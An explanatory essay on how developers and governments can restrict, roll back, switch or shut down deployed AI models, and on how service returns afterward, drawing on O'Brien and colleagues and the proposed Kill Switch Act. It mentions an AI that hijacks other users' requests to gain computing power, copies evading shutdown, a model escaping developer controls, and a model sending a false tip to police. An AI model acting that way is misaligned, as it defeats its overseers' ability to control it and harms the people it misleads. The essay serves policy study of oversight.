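In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues catalogued ways to restrict a deployed model. They called these "deployment corrections", and the Kill Switch Act uses the same term. The table ranks the main corrections by how much each one stops.

| Action | What the operator needs in advance | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a tool or function | A separate switch for each tool | The fault also shows up without that tool |
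| Limit users | Verified identities and a list of essential users | Attackers take over an approved account |
| Roll back to an earlier version | An earlier version that is ready to run | The earlier version has the same defect |
| Switch to another model | Prompts and tools tested on that model, and spare capacity | The second model is overloaded or has the same weakness |
| Shut down completely | Manual procedures for essential work | Copies keep running outside the developer's control |

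A developer can also weaken a model without removing any of its tools, by reducing how much text the model takes in at once, ending long sessions early, or stopping agents from setting themselves new sub-goals. These limits are useful if failures seem to arise in long autonomous tasks and nobody yet knows why.

Limiting access to approved customers works only if their accounts are secure. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, attackers use a leaked model to break through the filters on another company's model. The company considers letting only approved customers keep access, but cuts off everyone because the leaked model could help attackers hack into those customers' accounts.

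Rolling back to an earlier version keeps most of the service running, but it removes the defect only if the defect arose after that version. In the earlier example, a fleet-wide defect was 34% likely and would do 20 units of harm a day, while a full halt would do 1 unit a day through lost service. Suppose a rollback would reduce that last figure to 0.2 units. It is then better than a full halt only if the chance that the earlier version has the defect, given that the newer one does, is below about 12%. The operator can often estimate that chance better within minutes by sending the request that caused the failure to the earlier version.

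Switching models takes more than changing a name in a settings file. Software often requests a model by an alias, such as "latest", which the developer can point to a new version at any time. After the Fable 5 suspension, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised customers to check aliases, routing rules and automatic fallbacks for anything that still led to the suspended models. It also warned that customers' contracts or industry rules might require a separate review of the replacement. A company that keeps a list of the model version each product uses can do these checks in hours, but a company without one may not learn that a product used the suspended model until the product stops working.

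A full shutdown can mean taking the model off the market, cutting power to its servers or destroying the weights. Destroying the weights immediately would usually be a mistake, because investigators need them to reproduce the failure. The Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve the weights and its records of how the system behaved. Those records might otherwise be deleted before anyone discovers the failure. Anthropic planned to keep customer data on Fable 5 for 30 days, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, but the false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police took two months to come to light.

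### Who decides at 5 a.m.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that a developer's response plan state who can order each action. They describe a fictional incident in which, at one in the morning, a model begins to give answers unrelated to users' requests. An automatic rule suspends service for all but essential customers once more than 3% of answers are unsatisfactory. By five o'clock the security team has found that someone or something is tampering with requests. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader shuts the model down under authority the plan granted in advance.

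The automatic rule allows a fast halt, and the team leader can respond to failures that no rule anticipated. Toyota let any worker on its production line pull a cord to pause the line, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that AI developers consider sharing authority in a similar way. It seems sensible to let several people stop a fleet but require someone more senior to approve a restart, since a mistaken pause is usually easier to undo than a mistaken restart. The people who can order a halt should also work in different time zones, so that they aren't all likely to be asleep at the same time.

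A developer should tell customers about a halt in order of how much they stand to lose. O'Brien and colleagues propose contacting safety-critical users first, then other businesses, while individual subscribers might get an email and a public announcement. A developer whose contracts promise 99.9% availability can interrupt service for only about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, which gives it a reason to delay a halt or restore service too soon. Exempting safety halts from the promise would remove that pressure.

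### Why a halt can fail or do harm

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the ability to halt it. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run a copy on their own computers, and the developer usually doesn't know who they are. The developer can take down the original file, warn users and publish a corrected version, but each user decides whether to install it. Airlines restored the earlier A320 software within days because regulators could keep each aircraft on the ground until they did, and no authority has comparable control over downloaded weights. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework because most of its restrictions can't be enforced on them. The Kill Switch Act would not help much, since it covers companies that offer a model as a service, not those that only publish weights. Developers therefore need much stronger evidence of safety before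 publishing weights than before offering a model on their own servers.

Copies on a cloud partner's servers are easier to reach, but the developer may need the partner's help to stop them. O'Brien and colleagues recommend keeping records of who hosts each model and who holds its weights. Someone also has to check that the copies have stopped. Under the Kill Switch Act, the company would confirm this to DHS, which would verify it by audit or inspection.

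The harm from a halt grows as people come to depend on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days in 2022. Few other services relied on either model. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a shutdown could now cause deaths. They want developers and safety-critical customers to agree beforehand on a backup, which might be an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. Staff can serve as a backup only if there are enough of them and they still practise the work.

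A sudden move to the backup can overload it. Suppose that customers of a halted model send 100 requests a second to a backup that can answer 50. If their software automatically retries each failed request up to three times, the backup receives about 314 requests a second and still answers only 50. Longer waits between attempts would reduce the load, but half the original requests would still fail, so the operator has to choose which ones. Suppose 10 of the 100 come from essential services. The backup can serve all 10 if someone has identified them in advance and given them priority.

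The fallback may have the same defect. Earlier versions often share training data with their successors, and models from different companies make many of the same errors. In O'Brien and colleagues' fictional incident, the cause is the model itself, which has hacked into other users' requests to gain computing power. The developer refuses to restore any earlier version until it has tested whether that version could do the same. For essential work, this risk is a reason to keep one backup that isn't a language model.

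### Conditions for return

Ideally, an operator restores service after finding the cause and testing a correction. But containing the harm can be enough, as it was for the Boeing 787's batteries. An operator could return an agent to service with a firm limit enforced by ordinary code, if the limit blocked every serious form of the harm. Such a limit is easier to write for payments than for advice, where no simple rule separates dangerous answers from useful ones.

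Testers should first reproduce the original failure on the old version and then try it on the corrected one. If the failure used to appear in one attempt in 100, about 300 attempts without a failure show with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that it has become rarer. Showing that it now appears less than once in 10,000 attempts takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure. Some of these attempts should use different wording, tools and tasks, because the correction may fix only the known case. The correction can also cause new faults, so testers should repeat the usual tests.

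Service can then return in stages, starting with customers who can tolerate errors and have people checking the output. If a remaining defect makes each copy fail once in 10,000 days on average, the operator needs to run 10,000 copies for three days, or 1,000 for a month, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Running more copies won't reveal the defect sooner if a date or a news event triggers it, so at least one stage should last for weeks.

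O'Brien and colleagues want outside testers involved before a model returns to service, and an "extremely high bar" for one that has shown it can cause a catastrophe. If no reliable correction exists, they say, the developer should retire the model. They suggest that reviews could follow the example of the pauses in COVID-19 vaccine trials. When a participant fell seriously ill, the company or an independent safety board could pause the trial. The board investigated and could recommend restarting, staying stopped or restarting slowly with more tests, and regulators then reviewed its advice. This kept the company from deciding alone, but the process could be slow. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one trial.

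The Kill Switch Act covers resuming service in much less detail than halting it. A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and DHS would have five days to answer. If DHS didn't answer, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. But the bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test that a corrected model could pass to have the order lifted. Officials would have to improvise the conditions for resuming service, as they did for Fable 5.

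### Should governments have a standing power to ground models?

The main argument for a standing power is that a developer may not bear all the harm from a defect in its model. In the earlier example, a halt was worthwhile when the chance of a defect was above 5%. If the developer would bear only a quarter of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, but the whole cost of the halt, it would gain from halting only above 20%. Between 5% and 20%, the public would want the model stopped, but the developer would have a financial reason to keep it running. A government could also act on a defect that several companies' models share, when no single developer wants to be the first to stop.

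Anthropic's objection to the June order shows the danger of giving officials the power to order a halt. They can misjudge technical evidence, and a government in conflict with a company could use the power as a punishment. Expertise is also scarce. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says a proposed federal check on new releases would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity", meaning the staff and tools of the Commerce Department's testing centre. The same would be true of emergency orders. A halt may also achieve little if attackers can move to another model, and a switch that stops every copy is a new shared weakness, because one forged or mistaken order could cut off everyone.

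Anthropic wants any such power to be narrow. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the company's draft bill, which Politico obtained, would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. These limits would prevent many unjustified orders, but a strict reading of "imminent" would recreate the problem the FAA faced after the first 737 MAX crash, when nobody could have shown that a second was about to happen.

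A standing power still seems better than none, because the June order suggests that a worried government will act anyway, using whatever law is available. Longer orders should require stronger evidence. Officials could impose a restriction or halt of a few days over a serious but unproven concern if they gave the developer their reasons and evidence in writing. The order would then lapse unless independent testers had reproduced the failure or the developer had refused to let them try. Among the current bills, the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders come closest to this. Even a short halt could do serious harm in a hospital or a power grid, so the law should also let officials exempt essential users and choose a narrower restriction where one would work.
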